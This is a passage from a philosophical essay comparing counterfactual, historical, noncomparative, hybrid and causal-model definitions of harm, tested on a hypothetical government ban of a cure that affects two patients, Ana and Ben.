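Unruh answers that the man is worse off than he was before he caught the cold. He is therefore already in a harmed state, and the extra day makes the harm more severe by prolonging it. She accepts that this may not explain why the person who warmed the room harmed him. If it doesn't, she says, the historical account is a worse account of harming than of being in a harmed state.

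Perry suggests, very tentatively, that the body has a natural potential to heal itself, and that interfering with this potential may count as making a person worse. He recognizes that any prevented benefit could be redescribed as interference with some "potential", so his suggestion depends on the potential being natural, meaning that it belongs to the affected person's nature. Neither Ana nor Cora has such a potential, because their bodies were not going to recover without help, and the cure was coming from a laboratory. Perry's suggestion would therefore treat a man who sabotages Ana's immune system differently from a man who sabotages the laboratory, though it is hard to see why Ana should care which of them kept her ill.

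Newborns have no earlier condition to compare with. In *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2024) imagines that Celia takes a medication before she becomes pregnant, which causes her child, Dylan, to be born with a painful condition. Dylan was never better off, so on the historical account he isn't harmed. The philosopher David Velleman accepts conclusions of this kind. Unruh thinks this one is implausible, and counts people as harmed if they are badly off, even if they were never better off. Perry again appeals to natural potential when he discusses a case where a woman's injury before conception causes her child to develop only one arm. He suggests that a fetus has a natural tendency to grow two.

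That suggestion may help with the arm, but it does little for inherited disease. An embryo that carries the genes for a disease has no natural tendency to develop without it. Most of the children whom Savulescu and his co-authors hoped to help through gene editing would have had their illnesses from the start, so on the historical account a ban on the research could not harm them by leaving them ill.

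Rabenberg draws a different conclusion from these cases. He keeps the view that every worsening is a harm, but adds that a person is also harmed when something prevents them from receiving a benefit in some respect and so keeps them badly off in that respect. Unlike the man with the cold, the healthy man in another of Rabenberg's examples has taken a pill that would give him a bodybuilder's physique. Warming the room stops the pill from working, but it doesn't harm his health, because his health was already good. With this addition, the thief's victim is harmed and Ben isn't. However, the account now needs a threshold for being badly off, which a simple before-and-after comparison doesn't need.

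### Taking a technology away

In the example so far, the technology has never arrived. Suppose instead that it came a year ago, so Ana is now at 70 and Ben at 95. The state then bans it, and within a year Ana falls to 20 and Ben to 80, the same levels as under the original ban.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Technology never arrives | 50 to 20, a fall of 30 | 80 to 80, no fall |
| State takes technology away | 70 to 20, a fall of 50 | 95 to 80, a fall of 15 |

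On the historical account, withdrawing the technology harms Ben but preventing it doesn't, even though he ends up in the same condition either way. This is because the account counts only goods that people have had. Ana's condition also worsens more after a withdrawal than after prevention, but blaming the state for the decline still requires a premise about causes.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin regards results like this as a defect, since two people who end at the same level count as one harmed and one benefited merely because they started at different levels. Perry replies with an example of two patients who have schizophrenia, one severely and one mildly. One person relieves the first patient's condition and another worsens the second's, until both patients are about equally ill. It seems quite right to say that the first benefited and the second was harmed. Unruh adds that people can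 generally claim compensation for losing well-being, but generally not for merely failing to receive a benefit.

These are good reasons to think that history matters to what people are owed. They are weaker as a guide to policy, because they make so much depend on timing. To avoid harming anyone like Ben, a government would have to ban a technology before he could enjoy it. If it waited until the technology had improved his life, the same ban would harm him, even though the delay would have given him a better year.

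In a middle case, a technology exists but a particular person hasn't used it yet. Perry compares the detained pageant contestant with one who can't enter because the organisers have cancelled the event for financial reasons. The second contestant has also lost the option, but he finds it unclear whether she has been harmed, at least in the way she would have been if the contest had gone ahead without her. He calls this point speculative. A patient whom the state bars from a drug that others can buy resembles the detained contestant. Ana is closer to the second contestant, or perhaps even less like the detained one, since there was no technology for her to choose on the day of the ban. The laboratory scientists did have an option that day, which was to carry on working, so by Perry's reasoning they have a clearer claim than Ana to say that the ban harmed them.

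A lost prospect might still be an injury of another kind. In *Rethinking Injury and Proximate Cause*, a comment on Perry's paper, Goldberg (2003) treats harm as one type of injury in tort law, alongside violations of rights and lost expectancies. Ana could then say that the ban injured her by defeating an expectation, without claiming that it harmed her. But she would need to show that the law protects this expectation, and most people have no legal claim to an unfinished cure.

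### Which day counts as before

Unruh's later paper compares a person's well-being at one time with their well-being at an earlier time, but does not specify the earlier time. The choice makes a large difference for Ana. If she was at 85 before she fell ill, she is now 65 points worse off, but she had lost 35 of those points before the state did anything. Unruh's answer about the man with the cold relies on choosing a particular earlier time.

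The causal version narrows the choice of baseline, because the natural one is the moment just before the event that supposedly did the harm. But it may be unclear which event that is. Suppose Ana was at 60 when a minister announced the ban, at 50 when parliament passed it and at 45 when it took effect. If she ends at 20, she has fallen by 40, 30 or 25, depending on the event chosen. The announcement may be the right starting point if investors abandoned the laboratory immediately, but the date the ban took effect is better if work continued undisturbed until then.

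Ben's result can also change with the starting date. Suppose he was at 80 in January, joined a pilot scheme that raised him to 95 by June, and returned to 80 after a ban in July. He has lost 15 points since June, but a minister could compare him with January and say that the ban merely put him back where he was.

The length of the interval matters too. Ben stays at 80 because the case follows him for only one year. Over forty years he will probably decline as most people do, perhaps to 50. If the banned technology would have slowed ageing, his position by then is like Ana's. He is 30 points worse off than on the day of the ban, and whether the ban harmed him depends on whether it was one of the causes of his decline.

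## Third test: judge the condition itself, without comparison

On the noncomparative account, only a person's present condition matters, so there is no need to choose a starting date. Cora, who has been ill since birth, is therefore in a harmed state, even though she has never been better off. So is a child born with an inherited disease. Ben is healthy and at 80, so he isn't harmed, however much the technology would have done for him.

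In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg say the two most prominent accounts of harm are the counterfactual account and the view that harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state. On this second view, a critic who claims the ban harmed Ana must show that her condition is bad in itself and that the ban caused it. Noncomparative accounts like this one differ mainly over what makes a condition bad, but the critic will usually find it harder to prove causation.

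### What makes a condition bad

Shiffrin's *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012) starts from the common moral belief that preventing and relieving harm matters more than providing equal or even larger benefits. She thinks a surgeon may injure an unconscious patient to save her from something worse, but may not break a healthy patient's arm without consent to give her a great benefit. Comparative accounts have difficulty explaining this difference because they treat harms and benefits as movements in opposite directions along one scale.

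Shiffrin proposes, in a passage Rabenberg quotes, that a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it creates "a substantial clash or a severe gulf between it and one's will". Pain intrudes on a person's attention, a disability can obstruct what she sets out to do, and death makes it impossible for her to act on her will. A condition can be a harm even if it is natural or common. Shiffrin counts ordinary diseases and natural deaths as harms because we have strong reasons to relieve or prevent them, and these reasons are no weaker when the same thing happens to everyone. Whether a condition is a harm can also depend on the person's surroundings. Deafness is often a harm in a community where nearly everyone hears, but perhaps not in nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, where both hearing and deaf people used sign language.

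Badly wanting the banned technology wouldn't be enough to make Ben's condition a harm. Shiffrin says many of a person's preferences can go unfulfilled without making her life foreign to her. She makes an exception for someone who is persistently frustrated in all or very many of them.

In *Harming as Causing Harm* (2009), which revises a 2004 paper, Harman says that one harms a person by causing pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. She is mainly interested in cases like that of a woman whose temporary condition means she will have a blind child if she conceives now and a sighted one if she waits three months. The sighted child would be a different person, so conceiving now makes nobody worse off than they would have been. Harman thinks it still harms the blind child, because it causes him to be blind.

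Harman says that the items on her list are all worse in some way than the normal healthy state for a member of one's species. Ben is already in that state, so the ban can't have left him below it. But if the technology later became as ordinary as vaccination, somebody would have to decide whether the normal state for a human being had risen to 95.

Each account has trouble with cases that the other handles. Shiffrin objects that Harman's standard covers only defects of health and doesn't capture, for instance, what is harmful about rape. Rabenberg objects that Shiffrin's account can't explain how a mouse is harmed, since he doubts that mice have wills. He also describes a man so depressed that he no longer wants anything. Breaking this man's arm obviously harms him, but it can't clash with his will. Severe illness can also leave people wanting nothing. If Ana were that ill, she would still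 count as harmed on Harman's list, but might not on Shiffrin's definition.

A score of 20 isn't enough to tell which of these conditions Ana is in. But if her disease is painful and disabling, and she still minds it, she is in a harmed state under both accounts.

### Whether the ban caused it

If the disease alone caused Ana's condition, noncomparative accounts don't count the missing cure as a harm. The disease was in her body before the state acted, and it would have taken the same course if nobody had ever thought of the technology. The ban did nothing to her body. On this view, Ana is in a harmed state, but her government didn't put her there, so it didn't harm her, even if it acted wrongly.

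Harman's assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. She assumes that if an event would not have happened without some action, then the action caused it, which makes the ban a cause of Ana's fall. Northcott reports that philosophers have widely accepted this assumption for decades, and have disagreed about whether something can also cause an event that would have happened without it, as Perry's two fires suggest. Someone can therefore reject the simple counterfactual theory, as Zhou does, and still accept Harman's assumption.

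The result also depends on whether the technology would have cured Ana. If so, the ban caused her to have the disease at the end of the year, and having a disease is on Harman's list. But 70 might be the score of someone with a milder form of the same disease. In that case Ana would have been ill with or without the ban, so the ban did not cause her to be ill.

Harman deals with this problem in response to an objection adapted from Matthew Hanser. A surgeon scrapes away some of the fatty tissue covering a nearly blind patient's retina, which improves his sight until it is only mildly impaired. In a bar, an angry man strikes someone with a broken bottle, and the victim's slightly poor sight worsens until it is as impaired as the patient's. Neither man caused a person to be visually impaired, since the victim and the patient already were, yet only the angry man seems to have harmed anyone.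 Harman therefore suggests that one can also harm someone by causing them to be in a particular bad state rather than a better one, as the angry man did and the surgeon didn't.

With this addition, the ban harmed Ana if it caused her to be at 20 rather than 70, even if she would have been ill at 70. It still did not harm Ben, because 80 is not a bad state. However, the phrase "rather than in a better one" adds a comparison to an account that was meant to avoid comparison.

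Shiffrin goes further in a footnote, writing that if I could easily relieve your suffering and don't, one could plausibly say that I harm you, although I have not made you worse off. She doesn't pursue the question, since her subject is harmful conditions and not who causes them. But if she is right, even a state that only refused to pay for the cure might have harmed Ana.

Northcott's houseplant example illustrates a good reason to resist this. He asks a friend to water his plants while he is away, but the friend forgets and they die. The plants would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, so if dependence is enough for causation, the Queen killed them. By the same reasoning, every rich person who could have paid for some way around the ban would be a cause of Ana's condition.

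Northcott explains this by saying that people pick out causes partly according to norms. They tend to name whatever was unusual, morally notable or not working properly, so they blame the friend and not the Queen. If we decide whether the ban caused Ana's condition in the same way, the answer depends on what we consider normal, and Pinker and Jonas would disagree about that as they do about the baseline. The noncomparative account was meant to avoid choosing a baseline, but we still have to choose one when we ask about causes. The ban is at least a better candidate for a cause than the Queen's inaction, because it was a deliberate act that stopped other people's work. Whether stopping a rescuer makes someone a cause of the death is a separate question.

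### Harm as the loss of a good

Northcott also classes Hanser's account in *The Metaphysics of Harm* (2008) as noncomparative, though it fits the description only partly. Hanser agrees that we can identify harms without comparing levels of well-being, but he thinks that harms are events and not conditions. As Rabenberg explains it, the simplest harm, which Hanser calls a level-1 harm, is the loss of some amount of a basic good, such as vision or intelligence. A level-2 harm is being prevented from gaining a basic good. A level-3 harm occurs when something that would have prevented a level-1 harm is prevented.

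Suppose Ana's fall from 50 to 20 is mostly a loss of mobility, which is a level-1 harm. The ban kept the technology from preventing that loss, so she also suffers a level-3 harm. If the technology would have made her more mobile than she was on the day of the ban, she suffers a level-2 harm as well. Hanser's account therefore counts a missing cure as a harm.

It can also count Ben as harmed, depending on what his 15 points would have consisted of. If they would have come from a better memory, the ban prevented him from gaining a basic good. If they would have come only from greater comfort, it may not have, because Hanser doesn't think every change in well-being involves a basic good.

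Rabenberg thinks Hanser counts too many things as harms. In one example, a friend can give him a pill that will turn him into a baseball player for either the Cubs or the Cardinals. Both would be pure improvements, but the Cardinals pill would be a much greater one. He asks for the Cubs pill and gets it. He has been prevented from gaining the larger benefit, but it seems absurd to say he has been harmed. Rabenberg also denies that level-3 harms are additional harms. In Ana's case there would be one harm, the loss of mobility, and the ban would be one of its causes or something that enabled it, which leads back to the dispute about causation.

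Northcott also objects that if the harm is the event of going blind, a day of blindness seems to be as great a harm as a lifetime of it. Hanser has suggested treating blindness as one long event, with the amount of harm depending on how long it lasts. Without an addition like this, his account can't distinguish a ban that delays Ana's mobility by a year from one that delays it by thirty.

### How bad is bad enough

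Ana's result depends on the threshold for a bad condition. If the threshold is 40, she is 20 points short of an acceptable level. If it is 25, she is 5 points short, and if it is 15, she isn't in a bad condition. Critics and supporters of the ban could each choose the threshold that suits them, just as they could choose a convenient alternative under the counterfactual account.

Shiffrin doubts that a single threshold for overall well-being could work, because a billionaire who breaks his leg is harmed even if his life as a whole stays far above any reasonable minimum. Rabenberg considers a version, on behalf of its defenders, that sets a separate threshold for each part of well-being, such as health, friendship or intelligence. These thresholds may vary with a person's projects and stage of life. This version correctly counts the broken leg as a harm. But it makes it easier to argue that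 Ben is badly off in some respect, for instance if he is a professional pianist whose hands are merely average.

Even with an agreed threshold, it is hard to say how much harm a ban has done. *Explaining Harm* (Pitcovski, 2022) states a version of the account on which an event is harmful to the degree that its total consequences are more intrinsically bad than intrinsically good for the person. If the ban caused Ana's condition, the harm is however bad it is to be at 20, regardless of the 70 she would otherwise have reached. If the technology would only have raised her to 21, her condition under the ban would be the same, so the harm would be just as large, provided the ban still counts as the cause. This calculation therefore omits the difference each technology makes, which a legislator would need to know when deciding which to allow first.

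### Falls from a high level, and incomplete recoveries

Rabenberg's main criticism is that people can be harmed without ever being badly off. He gives the example of a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence. She isn't in a bad condition, but the injury surely harmed her. He thinks the same about a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars.

Shiffrin denies that the billionaire is harmed, and many people would agree. The genius is a harder case for Shiffrin. She allows that a severe loss can be a harm if it leaves people in circumstances that are foreign to them, given how they see themselves and what they have invested in their lives. Rabenberg replies that the injury might also have given the genius average ambitions, so that nothing in her new life clashes with her will. He thinks the injury would still have harmed her.

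This affects whether taking a technology away counts as harm. If Ben has spent a year at 95 and a ban returns him to 80, he has lost 15 points but is not in a bad condition, so he has no complaint under Harman's list. He might have one under Shiffrin's account if he had taken up work during that year that he can no longer do.

The noncomparative account also seems to find harm where there is none. Suppose Rabenberg is 10 units below the threshold in some respect and a doctor raises him to 5 below it. He is still badly off, so he counts as harmed when the doctor has finished, which Rabenberg finds implausible. Harman replies that the doctor has only kept him out of a worse state. Rabenberg doesn't think this reply covers every case. If he uses a magic wand to replace your missing arm with one that hurts when you raise it, he has put you in a new, bad condition, but he hasn't harmed you.

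Rabenberg concludes that we can't tell whether someone is harmed just from the condition they are in, because we also need to know how they came to be in it. He finds support in ordinary language, where "Bob was sad on his way to the store" describes how Bob was, but "Bob was harmed on his way to the store" means that something happened to him. He still keeps part of the noncomparative account in his own view, which holds that preventing a benefit harms people only if they are left badly off.

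### Combining the second and third tests

Unruh thinks people use "harmed" both for losing something and for simply being badly off. She defends a hybrid account, on which a person suffers harm if and only if they are badly off or have less well-being than before. A person is badly off when they are below the neutral level, at which a life is going neither well nor badly, and "well-being" here means only what lies above that level. The genius is harmed because she has lost well-being, and Cora is harmed if her illness puts her below the neutral level.

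By this standard, Ana is in a harmed state wherever the neutral level is set. If it is above 20, she is badly off. If it is at 20 or lower, she still has less well-being than when she was at 50. Ben is not in a harmed state unless the neutral level is above 80.

Unruh argues that the account is more than two definitions joined by "or", because in both cases something has adversely affected the person's actual welfare. When Ben misses a benefit, his actual welfare stays the same, though it is lower than it would have been with the benefit. In *害のハイブリッド説の批判的検討*, a Japanese critique of the hybrid account, Honma (本間) replies that this still doesn't amount to a unified explanation of harm.

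The account is most useful here for failures to benefit. Unruh imagines that Ann stops Bob from buying a lottery ticket that would have won. Bob is no worse off than before and isn't badly off, so he suffers no harm and Ann can't have harmed him. She has prevented him from receiving a benefit, which Unruh thinks may well be objectionable, and more so than merely not giving him something. In another pair of cases, Ann stops either an ambulance on its way to Bob, who is in pain, or a driver who is about to deliver his Christmas present. In the first case, Bob is in a harmed state and stays in pain for longer, so it is plausible that Ann harmed him. In the second, he only goes without a present.

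In Ana's case the ban is like stopping the ambulance, and in Ben's it is like stopping the delivery, which is probably close to what most people think. But the hybrid account doesn't establish that the ban harmed Ana, because Unruh offers it only as an account of being in a harmed state. She finds it plausible that stopping the ambulance harms Bob, but someone who thinks that only the disease hurt Ana could also deny that stopping the ambulance harms Bob.

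In her later paper, Unruh explains why it may still feel natural to say that Ben was harmed. If Celia intercepts a birthday present that Ann has sent to Bob, she wrongs him, and the present was in a moral sense already his. People loosely call this harm. To make the same complaint, Ben would have to show that he was already entitled to the technology, which is harder when the technology did not yet exist.

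### If the disease kills her

Savulescu's argument was about deaths, and death is the hardest case for a noncomparative account. Pitcovski describes the familiar complaint that if death is simply ceasing to exist, it puts the person in no bad state and is harmful only because of the good years it takes away. Suppose Ana had died during the year. Her pain beforehand would be a harm, but her death might not be, in which case critics of the ban would lose their most serious charge.

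Harman avoids this problem by putting death on her list. Shiffrin says that a person's life may extend beyond her bodily existence, which would allow her to suffer harm after her body dies. Hanser calls death the loss of a person's vital powers. Rabenberg objects that people can lose only what they could exist without, such as a bicycle. He suggests that death could be very bad for someone without being a harm to them.

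Carlson and his colleagues raise the problem of death against the hybrid account, since the dead have no level of well-being that could be low or lower than before. Unruh could follow Harman and count death as bad in itself, or say that a life about to end is already worse than one that will continue. But she also offers the concession that death is, strictly speaking, the prevention of a benefit. Anyone who accepts this would have to say that the ban harmed Ana if she survived in pain but only prevented a benefit if she died. It would be strange for the charge against the state to be less serious because Ana died.

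In the original case Ana survives the year, and the three tests give these verdicts:

| Test | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual account | The ban harmed her by 50 points | The ban harmed him by 15 points |
| Historical account | She is 30 points worse off, and the ban harmed her only if it helped cause her decline | Not harmed |
| Noncomparative account | She is in a harmed state if 20 is bad in itself, and the ban harmed her only if it caused that state | Not harmed, though Hanser's version may count him as harmed |

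## Fourth test: state the default openly

In 2022, two groups of researchers published formal definitions of harm that can be applied only after the user states a baseline, which they call the default. The default can be an action, such as permitting the technology, or a level of well-being, such as Ana's 50. Both groups wanted definitions precise enough for automated systems that recommend treatments or drive cars, but the formulas also apply to a government that bans a technology.

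Both definitions use causal models, which describe a situation with variables and with equations that give each variable's value in terms of its causes. The delayed-cure case needs three variables. B is 1 if the state bans the technology and 0 if it doesn't, L is 1 if the laboratory finishes its work and 0 if it doesn't, and W is Ana's well-being a year later.

L = 1 − B

W = 20 + 50 × L

The ban sets B to 1, so L is 0 and W is 20. To find out what would have happened without the ban, we set B to 0, keep the equations the same, and get L = 1 and W = 70. For Ben, the second equation is W = 80 + 15 × L. Anyone who doubts that the technology would have worked has to write a different second equation, so we can at least see where the disagreement is.

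### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the counterfactual account but compare what someone did with a default action that the user chooses. When there is no uncertainty, their formula reduces to

harm = max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the actual action).

Utility here is the person's well-being, and "max" means the harm is zero if the default would have been no better. If the default is "no ban", the ban harms Ana by 70 − 20 = 50 points and Ben by 95 − 80 = 15.

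A supporter of the ban might prefer the default "no such technology", which gives 20 − 20 = 0 for Ana and 80 − 80 = 0 for Ben. The absence of a technology isn't an action the state could take, but Richens and colleagues also allow a policy or an event as the default. The supporter could get the same zeros by making the ban itself the default, but then the result would be zero whatever the ban did to Ana, because the ban would be compared with itself.

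The full formula also covers uncertainty, which the plain counterfactual account handled badly. Expected harm is the harm compared with each outcome the default might have led to, weighted by that outcome's probability. Suppose the technology had a 60 per cent chance of raising Ana to 70, a 30 per cent chance of leaving her at 20 and a 10 per cent chance of lowering her to 10. Compared with "no ban", the expected harm of the ban is 0.6 × 50 = 30 points. The matching formula for benefit gives 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility, here 20 − 49 = −29.

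In the golf clubs example, they choose the default to fit the story. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob a set of clubs. She has no obligation to give him any, so the default is that she doesn't, and her decision does him no harm. If Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands the clubs over. If having clubs is worth 1 to Bob and not having them is worth 0, withholding them harms him by 1. Alice's options and Bob's outcomes are the same in both stories, so the difference in harm comes entirely from the default.

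The default can also affect what a government should do, at least if the government thinks causing harm is worse than missing an equal benefit. Richens and colleagues model this by subtracting λ × harm from a person's utility, where λ is the decision-maker's aversion to harm. Suppose a riskier technology has a 90 per cent chance of raising Ben to 95 and a 10 per cent chance of lowering him to 60. His expected level is 91.5 if the government permits the technology and 80 if it bans it.

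If λ is zero, the state should permit the technology whichever default it uses. If the state treats a world without the technology as the default, permission has an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, and a state with λ above 5.75 should ban it. If it treats permission as the default, a ban has an expected harm of 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 points, and no positive λ could justify it. The choice of default therefore matters to somebody who gives extra weight to harm, but not to a utilitarian.

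### A default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use a level of well-being as the default instead of an action. They had already defined whether an action harms someone at all in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, and the later paper measures how much:

harm = max(0, min(default, alternative) − actual).

The alternative is the level the person would have had if the agent had acted differently. The formula subtracts the person's actual level from the default or the alternative, whichever is lower. If the agent had several alternatives, the harm is the largest result among them.

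| | Default | Alternative | Actual | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Ana | 50 | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| Ana | 70 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Ana | 100 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Ben | 80 | 95 | 80 | 0 |
| Ben | 95 | 95 | 80 | 15 |

The counterfactual account uses Ana's 70 as its baseline, and the historical account uses her 50. A noncomparative threshold can also serve as the default. If the threshold is 40 and the technology would have raised her only from 20 to 21, the harm is 1 point, because the formula measures harm from the lower of 40 and 21. Unlike a purely noncomparative measure, the formula therefore takes account of how little the technology would have done.

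The row with a default of 100 shows why the formula uses the lower figure. Perfect well-being was never available to Ana, so the ban can't have deprived her of it. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant bill of $100 in a place where the customary tip is 20 per cent. Each dollar of tip is worth 0.01 to the waiter, so the default is 0.2. Alice has only $5 and no way to get more. If she gives all $5, the waiter is below the default, but she hasn't harmed him, because she couldn't have given more. If she gives $1, she has harmed him by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, a tip of $20 or more doesn't harm him, even if she could have given more.

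*A Causal Analysis of Harm* introduces the tip as a realistic version of the golf clubs example. Batman thinks about tipping his waiter and decides to keep the money. It is natural to say that he harmed the waiter if this happens in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not in parts of Europe where nobody expects a tip. The causal model is the same in both places and the money can be worth the same to the waiter, so the difference has to come from the default. Changing the default has the same effect in the golf clubs example. If Robin is Batman's caddy and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season, then withholding them this year does harm him.

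### When the ban counts as a cause

On this second definition, a low score counts as harm only if the action caused it. Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's definition of causation for causal models, which has three requirements. First, the ban and Ana's condition must both have occurred. Second, changing the ban to permission must change her outcome, though we may hold some other facts fixed at their actual values when we make the change. Third, the cause must not include anything unnecessary.

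Being allowed to hold other facts fixed solves the problem of the state that would have seized the laboratories if it hadn't banned their work. On the plain counterfactual account, the ban did no harm because of this backup plan. But the state did not seize any laboratories. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the ban, Ana reaches 70. The ban therefore caused her condition and, with a default of 70, harmed her by 50 points.

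The result is the same if, without the ban, a neighbouring country would have cut off an ingredient. If two countries ban the technology and either ban would have been enough, neither ban is a cause by itself, but the two together are, and they harm her by 50.

Richens and colleagues object that this method blames people who did nothing harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer stays on the bank. The officer stays, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't fire and send the officer into the water, the soldier lives. Under this method, the officer therefore harmed the soldier by staying, even though no rescue could have succeeded.

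It is hard to accept the result about the backup plan and reject the result about the officer, since the reasoning is the same. Control doesn't distinguish the officer's case from the neighbouring country's, because the officer didn't control the snipers and the state didn't control that country's plans. It could explain only why a state shouldn't escape blame because of its own plans.

Richens and colleagues prefer to let the user decide which causal routes to count. They consider it legitimate to ask about either the ban's total harm, which is zero if the state would otherwise have seized the laboratories, or its direct harm, which excludes the ban's effect on the seizure and is 50. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* objects that letting the user choose provides another way to tailor the result, and that a principled method would need rules for choosing the routes.

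### One default for everybody, or one for each agent

In another objection from Richens and colleagues, Alice keeps her golf clubs, as she is entitled to, instead of giving them to Bob. She doesn't know that Eve plans to rob Bob but would be too afraid to if he had a club. Eve robs him. Eve harmed Bob only if the default is higher than his level after the robbery. But then Alice harmed him too, because he is below the default and would have been better off if she had given him the clubs.

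The same thing happens to Ana if the disease takes Eve's place. Suppose there is no ban, and the only scientist who could build the technology takes another job. With a default of 50, the scientist harms Ana by 30 points, just as the state did. The default is how well off Ana should be for the purposes of the comparison, and she falls equally far below it whoever was responsible. To blame the state but not the scientist, we would have to change Ana's default depending on whom we were accusing.

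A default action makes this easier, because each agent can have a different one. The scientist's default could be to work on whatever she likes, and the state's could be to leave laboratories alone. The scientist then does Ana no harm, and the state harms her by 50. This agrees with what many people think, but only because the person applying the formula chose defaults that produce the distinction.

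The two groups also disagree about medical treatments that work less well than others. A certain disease kills half of untreated patients, and two treatments each raise the survival rate to 80 per cent. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
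| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues use "no treatment" as the default. Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, while treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues use being cured as the default and consider every available alternative. Of the 20 per cent of patients who die after treatment 1, four fifths would have survived with treatment 2, which is 16 per cent of all patients. Richens and colleagues reply that doctors would normally call treatment 1 less beneficial for those patients rather than harmful.

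Beckers and colleagues make the strong point that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Likewise, if "no such technology" is always the default, a state could ban every new medicine for a century without harming a single patient. Richens and colleagues can avoid this problem because they don't insist on one default. In their example of a doctor who neglects a patient despite clinical guidelines, the default is the treatment the guidelines require, so the neglect does harm. But their formula still lets a user choose "no such technology" every time.

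Even the people who invented these definitions can leave a default unclear. Beckers and colleagues discuss a hospital that could kill a healthy man, Billy, and use his organs to save five dying patients. Their default is that everybody continues in their current state of health, and they conclude that killing Billy harms him while sparing him harms no one.

But the patients are alive now and will die without the organs. If the default is their present health, each of them will fall below it, and the transplant would have prevented this, so by the formula sparing Billy harms all five. It harms nobody only if the default is lower, namely the decline their illnesses were going to cause. Ana's "current state of health" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean the 50 she has on the day of the ban, which makes the harm 30, or the 20 her disease is leading to, which makes it 0.

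### What could justify a default

Neither group offers a general rule for choosing a default. Richens and colleagues compare the choice to choosing the control in a clinical trial, which the definition of a treatment effect leaves to the researcher. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* treats disagreement about defaults as normal. People who dispute whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may simply be using different defaults.

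Later work hasn't settled the matter. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adapts the causal approach to measure the harm an AI system would expect from its own decision, but someone still has to specify a baseline decision for comparison. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs no default. It takes whichever of two actions works better on average and counts as harmed anyone who would have done better under the other. This is useful for finding the victims of a generally good policy. In the delayed-cure case, however, permission is better on average and leaves nobody worse off, so nobody counts as harmed. The definition doesn't cover harm from the ban, because the ban is the worse action on average.

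The example of the waiter's tip suggests that custom can justify a default. Custom is easy to observe, and people plan their lives around it. But two descriptions of custom can both be true of the same country and still give Ana different defaults. Her default is 20 on the narrow description, that nobody customarily receives a medicine that doesn't exist yet, and 70 on the broader one, that patients customarily receive new medicines as laboratories produce them.

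Custom also changes, and a default that follows it can produce strange results. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this with an invented example about latent tuberculosis, in which doctors compare each new treatment with the current standard of care. The example has six possible outcomes, ranked from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| | Results | Average rank |
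|---|---|---|
| No treatment | One sixth die (1), five sixths still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Half develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), half are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Five sixths develop tuberculosis resistant to several drugs (3), one sixth are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

At least half of the patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, so doctors who want to harm as few patients as possible can adopt them as the new standard. At least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so the doctors can switch again. But at least two thirds would do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. At each step the doctors harmed no more people than they helped, but they ended with a treatment that harms most patients compared with the original standard.

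Sawant and Stensrud conclude that doctors should compare policies by average utility, because such a ranking can't be circular. Their example counts the patients who are worse off but doesn't measure how much worse off they are, so it doesn't refute a formula that measures the size of each harm. If the ranks are used as utilities, expected harm equals expected benefit in every comparison in the example. The example is still a good reason not to change the default each time a new policy becomes normal.

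A second possible justification for a default is the expected course of events. In the delayed-cure case the technology was about to arrive, so Ana's default is 70. But the prediction must leave out the ban. Otherwise a government could announce the ban a year in advance, wait until everybody expected Ana to be at 20, and then claim it had left her where they expected. Once we leave the ban out, this default gives the same answer as the counterfactual account.

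People can also disagree about which expectation matters. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* gives the example of a hospital where an automated system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do, but misses one patient's operable tumour. The patient dies. His family compares his death with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system, which is the best policy overall.

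Existing law provides a more definite default than custom or prediction. If the law already allows anyone to develop and sell medical technology, the ban leaves Ana below the level the law would have let her reach. But the ban becomes existing law as soon as it passes. If the state renews it a year later, the legal default is that Ana goes without the technology, so the renewal doesn't count as harming her. To avoid this, we would have to say which laws may set a default, which is hard to do without asking which laws are just.

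### What people normally get and what they are owed

The best-known attempt to combine these ideas is in the philosopher Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969), which distinguishes threats from offers. Nozick argued that a threat makes the consequences of someone's choice worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, while an offer makes them better. He meant "expected" to cover both what people predict and what morality requires.

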